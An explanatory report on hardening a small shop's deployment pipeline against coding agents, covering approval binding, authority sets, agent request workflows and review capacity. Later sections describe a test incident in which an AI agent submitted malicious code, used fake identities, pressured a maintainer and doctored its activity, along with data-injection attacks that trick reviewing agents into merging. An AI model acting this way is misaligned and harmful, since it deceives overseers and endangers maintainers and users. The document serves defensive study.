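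Many builds aren't reproducible. An image may contain its creation time, or list its files in a different order on each run, and either changes the digest, so a mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering. The team can still install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original, which avoids problems in the first pipeline but makes the team depend entirely on the second.

The Go language shows that rebuilding can work on a large scale. Most Go programmers download modules from a proxy that packages the source code for them. According to SLSA, people trust the proxy because anyone can reproduce its packages, and a public database of checksums ensures that everyone receives the same files.

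Rebuilding is probably worthwhile for the shop's catalogue package, which is mostly text files and is released once a month. Making the whole container image reproducible could take weeks of work. VirtusLab warns that revoking a stolen credential doesn't repair anything an attacker has already built with it, so the shop should still be able to rebuild its image through a separate path after an attack.

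The table shows how each check would do on its own against four attacks. In the last three, the attacker acts before the maintainer approves the image. Admission policy is not in the table because it only enforces the other checks.

| Attack | Digest match | Signature from a separate signer | Provenance at Level 2 | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a tag to an older, properly built image after approval | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
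| Uploading an image built elsewhere with a stolen registry credential | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Poisoning the cache of a genuine release build | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |
| Adding a malicious dependency to the lockfile | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The shop should start with digests and provenance. They stop different attacks, and on GitHub neither requires the team to store a signing key.

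### Approved files that depend on other files

An image's digest determines which program runs, but a deployment usually reads other files too. These might set the servers' permissions or the number of approvals a risky change needs. If a maintainer approves only the deployment workflow, somebody can change the outcome by editing one of these files.

This is indirect poisoned pipeline execution, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1677 Poisoned Pipeline Execution* lists alongside the direct form. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examines what happens when someone makes such an edit after an approval but before the approved run.

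The main example uses Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from descriptions in text files. A reviewer approves deploy.yml, a workflow that runs the command `terraform apply`, and the approval system stores the digest of that file. The command reads a directory of Terraform files, one of which loads another file that sets access permissions. After the approval, somebody edits the permissions file to let the deployed role write to a storage bucket. The system checks deploy.yml, finds its digest unchanged and lets the deployment run, so the role gains a permission that the reviewer never saw.

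The attacker needs only an ordinary contributor's write access to that file. An agent could make the same change without bad intent, for example by widening a permission to make a failing test pass.

### The authority set

Hossen defines the authority set of a task as all the files in the repository that its run is configured to read. The set includes the approved file and every file reached from it, directly or through other files. If *A* is the authority set and *S* is the set of files that an approval covers, then:

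- the approval is **sound** if *S* contains every file in *A*
- the approval is **exact** if *S* = *A*, so that it covers nothing else.

A sound approval becomes invalid whenever something that matters changes. If it is sound but not exact, it will sometimes also become invalid after a change that doesn't matter, and somebody has to approve the task again. Terraform loads every file in a directory, so a sound approval must also cover the list of files there. Otherwise an attacker could add a file without altering any of the approved ones, and the approval would remain valid.

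To bind an approval to a set of files, a program sorts their paths, computes the digest of each file, joins the paths and digests into one text, and computes the digest of that text. A change to any file changes the final digest.

Finding the files is the hard part. Hossen searched GitHub for workflows and similar files that refer to other files, and drew up candidate authority sets for 30 of them. After checking each reference by hand, Hossen left 8 sets unchanged, corrected 12, and excluded 10, mostly because they were impossible to complete. The final 20 sets, each from a different repository, contain 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5.

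### How often the approved file stays the same

Hossen then examined up to 500 past commits in each of the 20 repositories, 5,251 in all. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same, so a system that compared only that file's digest would have missed the change.

All 296 were ordinary development rather than attacks, and they occurred in 15 of the 20 repositories. An attacker's edit would be harder to notice because it would look like the many harmless ones around it.

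The exact percentage is less certain. A single repository that deploys with Terraform accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Allowing for the small number of repositories, Hossen gives a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. The share also varies with the kind of task, from 145 of 184 where charts and infrastructure files determine what a deployment installs to 1 of 24 where a script generates the workflow files, since people change the script and its output together. Hossen chose repositories in which the approved file refers to others, so the result doesn't apply to repositories where the approved file stands alone.

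Hossen tested two such edits on local copies of real repositories. One added permission to write to a bucket, as in the Terraform example. The other changed one line in a settings file, reducing the number of human approvals for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both edits, but a check on the authority set rejected them. In a third test, on a small purpose-built example, a local approval gate ran the altered deployment when it checked one file and refused when it checked all three.

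### Agents as authors of the approval record

Coding agents already describe their planned actions to the people who approve them, so having them list the files too would be convenient. In June 2026, Hossen tested this with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent wrote approval records for a Terraform deployment, a Kubernetes deployment, a policy decision and a control task that needed only one file. Each agent repeated every task eight times in each of four record formats.

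One format let the agent bind a whole set of files. After Hossen excluded two runs in which Codex had read an earlier reference answer, 62 records in this format remained. Of these, 59 covered every audited file in the agent's workspace, but only 24 covered exactly those files. The other 35 also covered extra files, usually the rest of a directory, including its documentation and examples.

The average result is good, but it includes 16 records for the control task, which had only one file to find. All three failures came from Claude Code on the Terraform deployment, which it covered in only five of eight runs. Two of the failed records listed five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files, although Claude Code's accompanying summaries mentioned that the workflow used Terraform. The third record covered every file in the repository but wrote the paths in the wrong form, so a checker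 would have rejected it harmlessly.

The agents computed the digest correctly in 61 of the 62 records, but they varied in which files they included. In 16 runs of the Terraform task, with the same files and instructions, they chose five different sets of files. Each record contains only a name and a digest, so one that omits every Terraform file looks just like a complete one.

The agents also couldn't reliably tell when one file was enough. In another format, they could report that a single file didn't cover the task. They did so in 44 of 48 runs on tasks that needed several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs on the control task, where one file was enough, so a checker would learn almost nothing from the report.

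Newer models may well list the files more accurately, but a team would still need some way of noticing the occasional bad record. Hossen therefore recommends that the checker compute the digest itself and verify the set of files against a source other than the agent. There are three such sources:

- **The tool's own inputs.** Terraform can save a plan that contains the configuration it read, and then carry out exactly that plan.
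- **A list in the repository.** The team reviews the list like any other file, and the approval covers the list as well.
- **A directory rule.** The approval covers everything in certain directories, which is simple but leads to extra requests. In two of the three tasks with several files, one relevant file was outside those directories, so the team would have to add it by name.

The agent's list can still serve as a proposal to check against one of these. For a Terraform deployment, the saved plan seems best, because it comes from the program that will make the changes and nobody has to maintain a list. The deployer must also run the same files it checked, without fetching them again.

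### Binding an approval to a commit or to the authority set

A simpler way to get a sound approval is for the reviewer to approve a whole commit and the deployer to run exactly that commit. Nobody has to work out which files matter, because the approval covers them all. But any later commit invalidates the approval, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation.

The table uses Hossen's 5,251 commits to compare the cost of keeping an approval in force:

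| What the approval covers | Commits that require a new approval | Relevant commits missed, out of 542 |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| The authority set | 542 | 0 |
| The whole commit | 5,251 | 0 |

Standing approvals in Codex and Claude Code work in the first of these ways. When a user lets the agent run a command without asking, the approval is tied to the command's text, so it still applies if the files the command uses change later.

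In a team that makes 20 commits a day, an approval bound to the whole commit would need renewal 20 times a day, too often for anyone to keep reading it carefully. An approval bound to the authority set would need renewal about twice a day. With the authority set, policy decisions required a new approval least often (20 of 1,034 commits), and actions defined inside the repository required one most often (131 of 277). Hossen calculated these figures by applying each repository's current authority set to its whole history, which is a simplification.

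For a single release, the commit is the better choice, and Hossen recommends it wherever a run can be tied to one. The shop needs a new approval for every release anyway, so using the commit adds no approvals. The maintainer can approve the image's digest together with the commit that contains the deployment files. The deploy job must then fetch that commit by its hash. If it fetches "main" instead, it also gets anything merged since the approval, which is the same problem as a moved tag.

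The authority set is useful for standing approvals, such as letting the deployer run the same maintenance task every night. The shop's agent should have no standing approval for production commands, since it shouldn't be able to run them at all.

Both methods cover only files in the repository. A deployment can also change when someone moves a third-party action's tag or an administrator edits a setting in the cloud provider's console. The shop needs a workflow lockfile to fix the versions of its actions, and it has to control access to the console separately.

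## What an agent can cause without deployment access

An agent with no deployment credential can still affect the online shop's users by asking the deployer to act or by writing code that a maintainer accepts. The design deliberately allows both. Approving an exact commit and digest ensures that the deployer installs what a maintainer approved, but the maintainer may have approved something harmful.

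### How GitHub Agentic Workflows handles requests

GitHub Agentic Workflows gives the agent no write permissions. The agent records the changes it wants, and separate jobs carry out the ones the team allows. The team describes the task in a text file with the agent's settings at the top, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary workflow. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a run goes like this:

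1. One job checks whether the person who triggered the run has the required role. Another cleans up the text of the issue or comment, for example by removing links to unknown sites.
2. The agent works in a container with read-only access to the repository, and its requests go into a file.
3. A detection job, which can't write to the repository either, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code in the requests and any proposed changes.
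4. If it finds nothing, further jobs carry out the requests, with only the permissions those requests need.

Three other containers control what the agent can reach. The firewall container sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy that blocks any site not on the team's list. The API proxy is a credential broker that holds the language model's key and forwards the agent's calls to the model. A gateway starts the agent's other tools in separate containers and holds the tools' credentials, including the token for reading GitHub.

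GitHub warns against relying on the API proxy to tell the agent apart from other code in the same container, so a malicious package running there could presumably use the model at the team's expense.

The agent also needs compilers and other programs installed on the runner. GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the runner's disk and hides selected folders by mounting empty ones over them. According to the documentation, one mode also lets the agent read and write the runner's home directory, where set-up steps may have left credentials.

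After the agent finishes, a program checks its requests in a fixed order. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the program to check the form and number of requests, clean up their text and links, and confirm that they concern a permitted repository before it calls GitHub. By default, the agent can create one issue per run. The team can permit other operations and set a limit for each, such as three pull requests per run.

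The detection job is a weaker check because it normally uses the same AI model as the agent, with different instructions. It also reads the agent's original prompt and output, so text that misled the agent might mislead it too. Teams can add conventional scanners, which don't follow injected instructions, to this job.

GitHub also logs activity at the firewall, the API proxy and the gateway, so that a team can reconstruct what a misbehaving agent did.

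### Requests that can lead to a deployment

How much the agent can cause depends on which requests the team permits. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists several dozen types. Most of them are harmless to the shop's users, but a few could change what the shop runs:

| Request | How it could reach users | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Start another workflow | The workflow may deploy | Permit only test workflows |
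| Merge a pull request | A merge may start a deployment | Leave it off |
| Approve a waiting workflow run | The run goes ahead without a person's approval | Leave it off |
| Review a pull request | An approving review may satisfy a branch rule | Permit comments only |
| Add a label | Some labels start workflows | Block those labels |

In one of GitHub's examples, the agent can start a deployment workflow and choose "staging" or "production" as the target. It can therefore start a production deployment without holding a production credential. GitHub checks that the workflow is on the team's list of allowed workflows, but not whether it is a good time to deploy. If the deployment job belongs to a protected environment, a named reviewer still has to approve it.

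A team can also put the jobs that carry out the agent's requests in a protected environment, so that a person approves them before anything changes. A preview mode shows what the agent would have done but doesn't carry it out, which helps the team learn how a new agent behaves.

### The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a privileged component that misuses its own authority at someone else's request. HashiCorp's *Before you build agentic AI, understand the confused deputy problem* describes a user, application or machine tricking a system with higher privileges into exposing data, doing damage or giving access to restricted functions. The attacker never obtains the component's credential, so keeping credentials away from the agent doesn't prevent the attack.

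Suppose the shop's agent may ask the deployer to install any version that a maintainer has approved. A stranger uses a bug report to persuade the agent to request version 38, which dates from before the shop fixed a security hole in its login page. The request has the right form, the digest matches, the signature is valid and the provenance names the right repository, so the deployer installs version 38. The stranger then uses the hole to enter customers' accounts. The deployer's checks worked correctly, but they could not establish whether the shop had a good reason to return to version 38.

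An agent can cause the same harm without an attacker, for example by misreading an error log and asking for the wrong version.

GitHub's specification warns that an agent in its own product may stay within every limit and still produce content that seems legitimate but is inappropriate in context. It suggests monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review, which mostly find a problem after it has happened. That is acceptable for a misleading comment, which somebody can delete, but too late for a deployment that has exposed customers' accounts.

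Giving the agent fewer choices is safer. If the agent can only ask the deployer to install the latest approved release, it controls when the shop deploys but not which release it installs. The deployer can also refuse requests at certain times or limit them to one a day.

HashiCorp suggests passing the original user's permissions from one system to the next, so that a privileged system doesn't use its own authority for someone who lacks it. This is hard to apply to an agent that has read text by twenty people, because nobody can tell whose text led to the request. A cautious deployer would give the request only the authority of the least trusted of the twenty.

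GitHub similarly limits what the agent reads in public repositories, by default showing it only content from owners, members and collaborators. This would have kept the stranger's bug report from the shop's agent. But a team that uses an agent to sort bug reports from the public has to relax this setting, and the limit doesn't help when an attacker has taken over a collaborator's account.

### Whether an agent should be able to deploy

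Some teams may want the agent to start deployments deliberately. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment* recommends giving it a few narrow tools instead of a shell with production credentials. In its example, an insurer's customer portal has three:

- `release` installs a given version. In production, it also needs a change ticket.
- `status` waits until five minutes after the last release, then reports the rate of server errors for each part of the site.
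- `rollback` restores an earlier version. The agent can't choose which one.

Development, staging and production each have their own tool server and token because the permission rules in Claude Code can name a tool but can't restrict its inputs. With one shared `release` tool, a team couldn't allow releases to staging without also allowing releases to production.

In staging, the agent releases each merged commit and rolls it back if the error rate anywhere exceeds 1%. In production, the agent may use `status` and `rollback` on its own, but a hook (a program that Claude Code runs before it uses a tool) blocks `release` unless the release manager has authorised it. If the hook fails to run, the release stays blocked.

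The opposing view is that only people or fixed automation should change production. A fixed script does the same thing regardless of what an attacker writes in a bug report. On this view, even a narrow production tool gives the agent the direct access to production that the separation was supposed to remove.

Anthropic's example partly supports this objection. An agent job that can roll back production needs a production token, and the server that accepts the token also offers `release`. The hook runs on the agent's side, so malicious code that copied the token could presumably bypass the hook and call `release`. The server should therefore check the release manager's authorisation itself, or issue a token that works only for `rollback`.

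Anthropic also wants a person to authorise production releases, so the two sides differ mainly over what an agent may do in production without asking.

For a routine release, the agent can usefully write the release notes and collect the test results. Letting it send the final command adds little, since a script can install the approved commit just as quickly. A script could also apply the 1% error limit in Anthropic's staging example. The script is the better choice here because it does the same work without the risk of prompt injection.

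The case for letting an agent deploy is strongest when a release needs an urgent rollback. Suppose an online shop's 3 a.m. release breaks the checkout while both maintainers are asleep. An agent could restore the previous version within minutes, while a person might need an hour. A script could also do this if the failure raised the error rate, but not if the site charged the wrong shipping costs without producing errors. An agent might notice the wrong charges from customers' complaints, but an attacker could send fake complaints to make it remove a security fix. The shop could let the agent roll back only once, by one version, and block it from rolling back releases that fix security holes.

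A person should run any **destructive database migration**, such as deleting a column of customer data. `rollback` restores the program but not the deleted data, and the old program may fail without the column. None of Anthropic's three tools is for migrations, but a release can contain one, so the deployer has to recognise such a release and hold it. The shop can also first release a version that no longer uses the column, then delete the column weeks later, after a maintainer has approved the exact script and tested restoring a backup. An agent can write the script, but the deletion is rarely urgent enough to justify letting the agent run it.

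For rollbacks, the shop can combine the two designs. The agent records a request, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows, and a separate job that holds the production token checks the request against the limits and carries it out. The agent never holds the token, and the rollback takes only slightly longer.

### Approved code runs with production's credentials

An agent that can't deploy can still write code that somebody else deploys. The shop's storefront uses runtime credentials to read the customer database, take orders and contact the payment provider. Any code the agent wrote for the storefront has the same access, including to the customer database, which the agent itself could not reach.

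Suppose the agent proposes a better log for failed payments. The change works, but one line also writes customers' names and addresses to a file that anyone can download. A maintainer misses the line and approves the change. The build is clean, and the digest, signature and provenance are correct, because the image contains exactly what the maintainer approved.

Attacking production through submitted code is harder than using a stolen key. With a key, an agent can inspect production and adapt its commands to what it finds. Code has to pass review first, and its author has to guess what production looks like. An attacker can avoid the guessing by making the code fetch further commands from an outside server, which is one reason to restrict outbound connections from production as well as from the builder.

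### The malicious pull request of July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get harmful code into a real project through ordinary review, without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks, with 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents acted outside the test in ten of those runs, taking 19 actions against real people and organisations.

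In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted a pull request containing malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them or their coding agents to run malicious code.

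The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

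The agent had no write access to the project it attacked. It did not use the project's own credentials, so separating them more strictly would not have stopped the attempt.

The shop could make such a campaign harder to run from its own builder. The agents in AISI's test had open internet access, and Mythos 5 used an anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. An agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows that can reach only a few sites and request one pull request under a known account has no obvious way to create fake reviewers. It could still write a persuasive description of a harmful change.

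The test is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. But AISI had asked the models to attack a network, and had turned off the safeguards Anthropic uses in its generally available models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI notes that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent went beyond the scope even though it had everything it needed.

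It is also unclear whether the agent thought its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

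An agent's stated reasoning is therefore a poor basis for approving its work. A reviewer who reads that a strange change is "only for the test environment" should check what the change does and where it will run. In its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and the same argument applies to a delivery pipeline.

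### Pull requests that agents merged without reading

Mythos 5 failed because a person read its code. In July 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, showed how an attacker can make a reviewing agent skip that step. In their scenario, a developer asks a coding agent to review a pull request and merge it if the code is safe:

1. The agent fetches the description of the pull request, which the attacker wrote.
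2. The description contains a fake record of the agent fetching the code, followed by some harmless code as the supposed result.
3. The agent takes this record for part of its own history and concludes that it has already fetched the code.
4. It reviews the harmless code, finds nothing wrong and merges the pull request, which actually contains malicious code.

The attack worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. By default, all three ask the user before merging, but the explanation they showed came from the false record, so the merge looked safe. A developer could have caught the attack by reading the code separately, but the agent was supposed to save developers that work.

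Unlike ordinary prompt injection, which gives the agent a new instruction, this attack gives it false information while it keeps doing what the user asked. Defences that look for suspicious instructions therefore have little to detect. In tests against the best existing defences for agents, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and false data up to 50% of the time. With no special defence, six models mistook false entries for real ones in 31% to 43% of attempts when the data was in JSON, a common data format, and in 33% to 100% when it was on web pages. These figures measure how easily models confuse data in general, not how often an agent would merge a malicious pull request.

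The same technique can make a stranger's comment look like a maintainer's. In another of the researchers' attacks, a developer asked the agent to apply the maintainer's fix for a problem, and the agent ran the attacker's command on the developer's machine. If that machine holds a production key, the attacker can reach production directly.

Some of the defences Choi and colleagues assess can stop attacks that use false data, but each has a drawback. Strict rules about which data may influence which action take careful work to write, and removing suspicious characters from everything the agent reads makes the agent much less useful.

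Merging should be safer under a simpler rule, where the program that runs the agent refuses to merge a commit unless the agent has fetched that exact commit's code. The program can check which tools the agent really used, because the false record exists only in the text. This would defeat the attack as described, but it wouldn't improve the agent's judgement of the code. GitInject's manipulated reviews succeeded even though the agent had the real code.

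### What makes a review independent

A review is useful against a deceptive change only if the reviewer can't be misled in the same way as the author. Two agents running the same model may miss the same flaw. If each misses one malicious change in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, one in a hundred will get past both. If an attacker's text deceives both for the same reason, the second agent will catch almost nothing that the first missed.

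For the shop, an independent review means that:

- the reviewer fetches the code directly from GitHub, not from the agent's summary
- the reviewer reads the code before the description, which may contain an attacker's arguments
- the account that wrote the change can't approve or merge it
- a second account supporting the change counts for nothing unless the maintainers know the person.

The approval must also cover the exact commit, or somebody can change the code after it is approved. Staged publishing gives a maintainer one more chance to review the catalogue package before release.

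Independent review is the only one of these protections that acts before harmful code reaches users, and it worked in AISI's incident. But an attacker who runs agents cheaply can try hundreds of projects until one tired maintainer misses the harmful code. The shop should therefore assume that harmful code will occasionally get through, and limit what that code can do in production.

### Narrow runtime permissions

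The storefront has to read products and store orders, but it doesn't need to delete tables, change other programs' accounts or export the whole customer list. If the shop gives the storefront a database account without those rights, a harmful change to the storefront can't do these things. The shop can also have the payment provider collect card details directly, so that the storefront never handles them.

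The same limits should apply to outbound connections. The storefront only needs to contact the payment provider and a few delivery companies. If it can't connect anywhere else, code that copies customers' addresses has no easy way to send them out, though it could still hide them in a public web page, as happened with the payment log.

If the file that defines these permissions is in the repository, an agent can propose a new permission together with the change that needs it, so a reviewer should decide on the permission separately.

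Narrow permissions can't block harmful code without also blocking useful code that needs the same access. The storefront must read a customer's address to ship an order, so malicious code in the storefront can read it too. Narrow permissions work best when the program has distinct parts, such as a product search that never needs customer data and can run under its own account.

### Gradual rollout and tested rollback

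The shop can also send a new version to a small share of customers first and watch for problems. If the shop takes 2,000 orders a day, spread evenly, a faulty release sent to everyone exposes about 83 orders in the first hour, compared with about four if it goes to 5% of customers.

With so few orders, the shop may not notice the fault. If it affects one order in ten, there is roughly a 66% chance that none of those four orders fails. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, the shop needs about 29 orders, which takes seven hours at this rate. A large company would receive that many within seconds, so gradual rollout is much more useful to it than to a small shop.

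Gradual rollout also works far better against mistakes than against attacks. Malicious code can wait a week before doing anything, or act only when a particular customer logs in. Code that steals data needn't cause any errors, so a tool that reports only server errors, like the `status` tool in Anthropic's example, would show a healthy release. A copy of the program that serves 5% of customers normally has the same database credential as the other copies, so it can also read the records of the other 95%. Gradual rollout protects those records only if the new copy has narrower permissions during the trial.

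Rollback reduces how long a fault lasts. Anthropic recommends making it a single command and practising it regularly in staging, which is good advice whether an agent or a person runs the rollback. Practice runs should include the database, because the previous version of the program may not work with tables the new version changed.

Rollback can't recover stolen data or cancel emails already sent to customers. The shop also has to replace any credential the harmful code could read.

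### How much people can review

Every protection that relies on a person weakens as agents write more code. Suppose the shop's two maintainers each spend two hours a day on reviews. With 12 changes a day, they have 20 minutes for each. If agents raise the number to 60, the maintainers have four minutes for each, which is enough to see whether the tests passed but hardly enough to find a carefully hidden flaw.

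When code will run with access to customer data, the bottleneck created by manual approval is useful because it stops the shop from deploying more than it can check. According to GitHub's specification, manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. That is fair for labels and comments, where a mistake does little harm.

GitHub's limit on pull requests applies to each run, so an agent that starts every hour and opens one pull request per run can still produce 24 a day. At 20 minutes each, those take eight hours to review. The team could instead cap how many of the agent's pull requests are open at once, so that the agent can't add more until the maintainers catch up. A cap of five would also give the team a reason to assign the agent the five most valuable tasks.

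The maintainers should also focus on the changes where a mistake would do the most damage. A change to the wording of a help page may need a minute, but changes to logins, payments, dependencies, database migrations, permissions or workflow files need a careful reading, however small they are. A fixed program should sort changes by the files they touch, because an agent that sorts its own changes could label a dangerous one as routine. Sorting by file can also miss dangerous changes, such as a help page edit that loads a new script, so the maintainers should sometimes pick an apparently routine change at random and read it in full.

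Agents can take over some of the checking by writing tests, explaining unfamiliar code and pointing out lines that deserve attention. A false alarm from an agent wastes only a few minutes, but a false reassurance can do much more harm. The shop can therefore let an agent send a change back or ask for a closer look, but should not let its approval replace a maintainer's.
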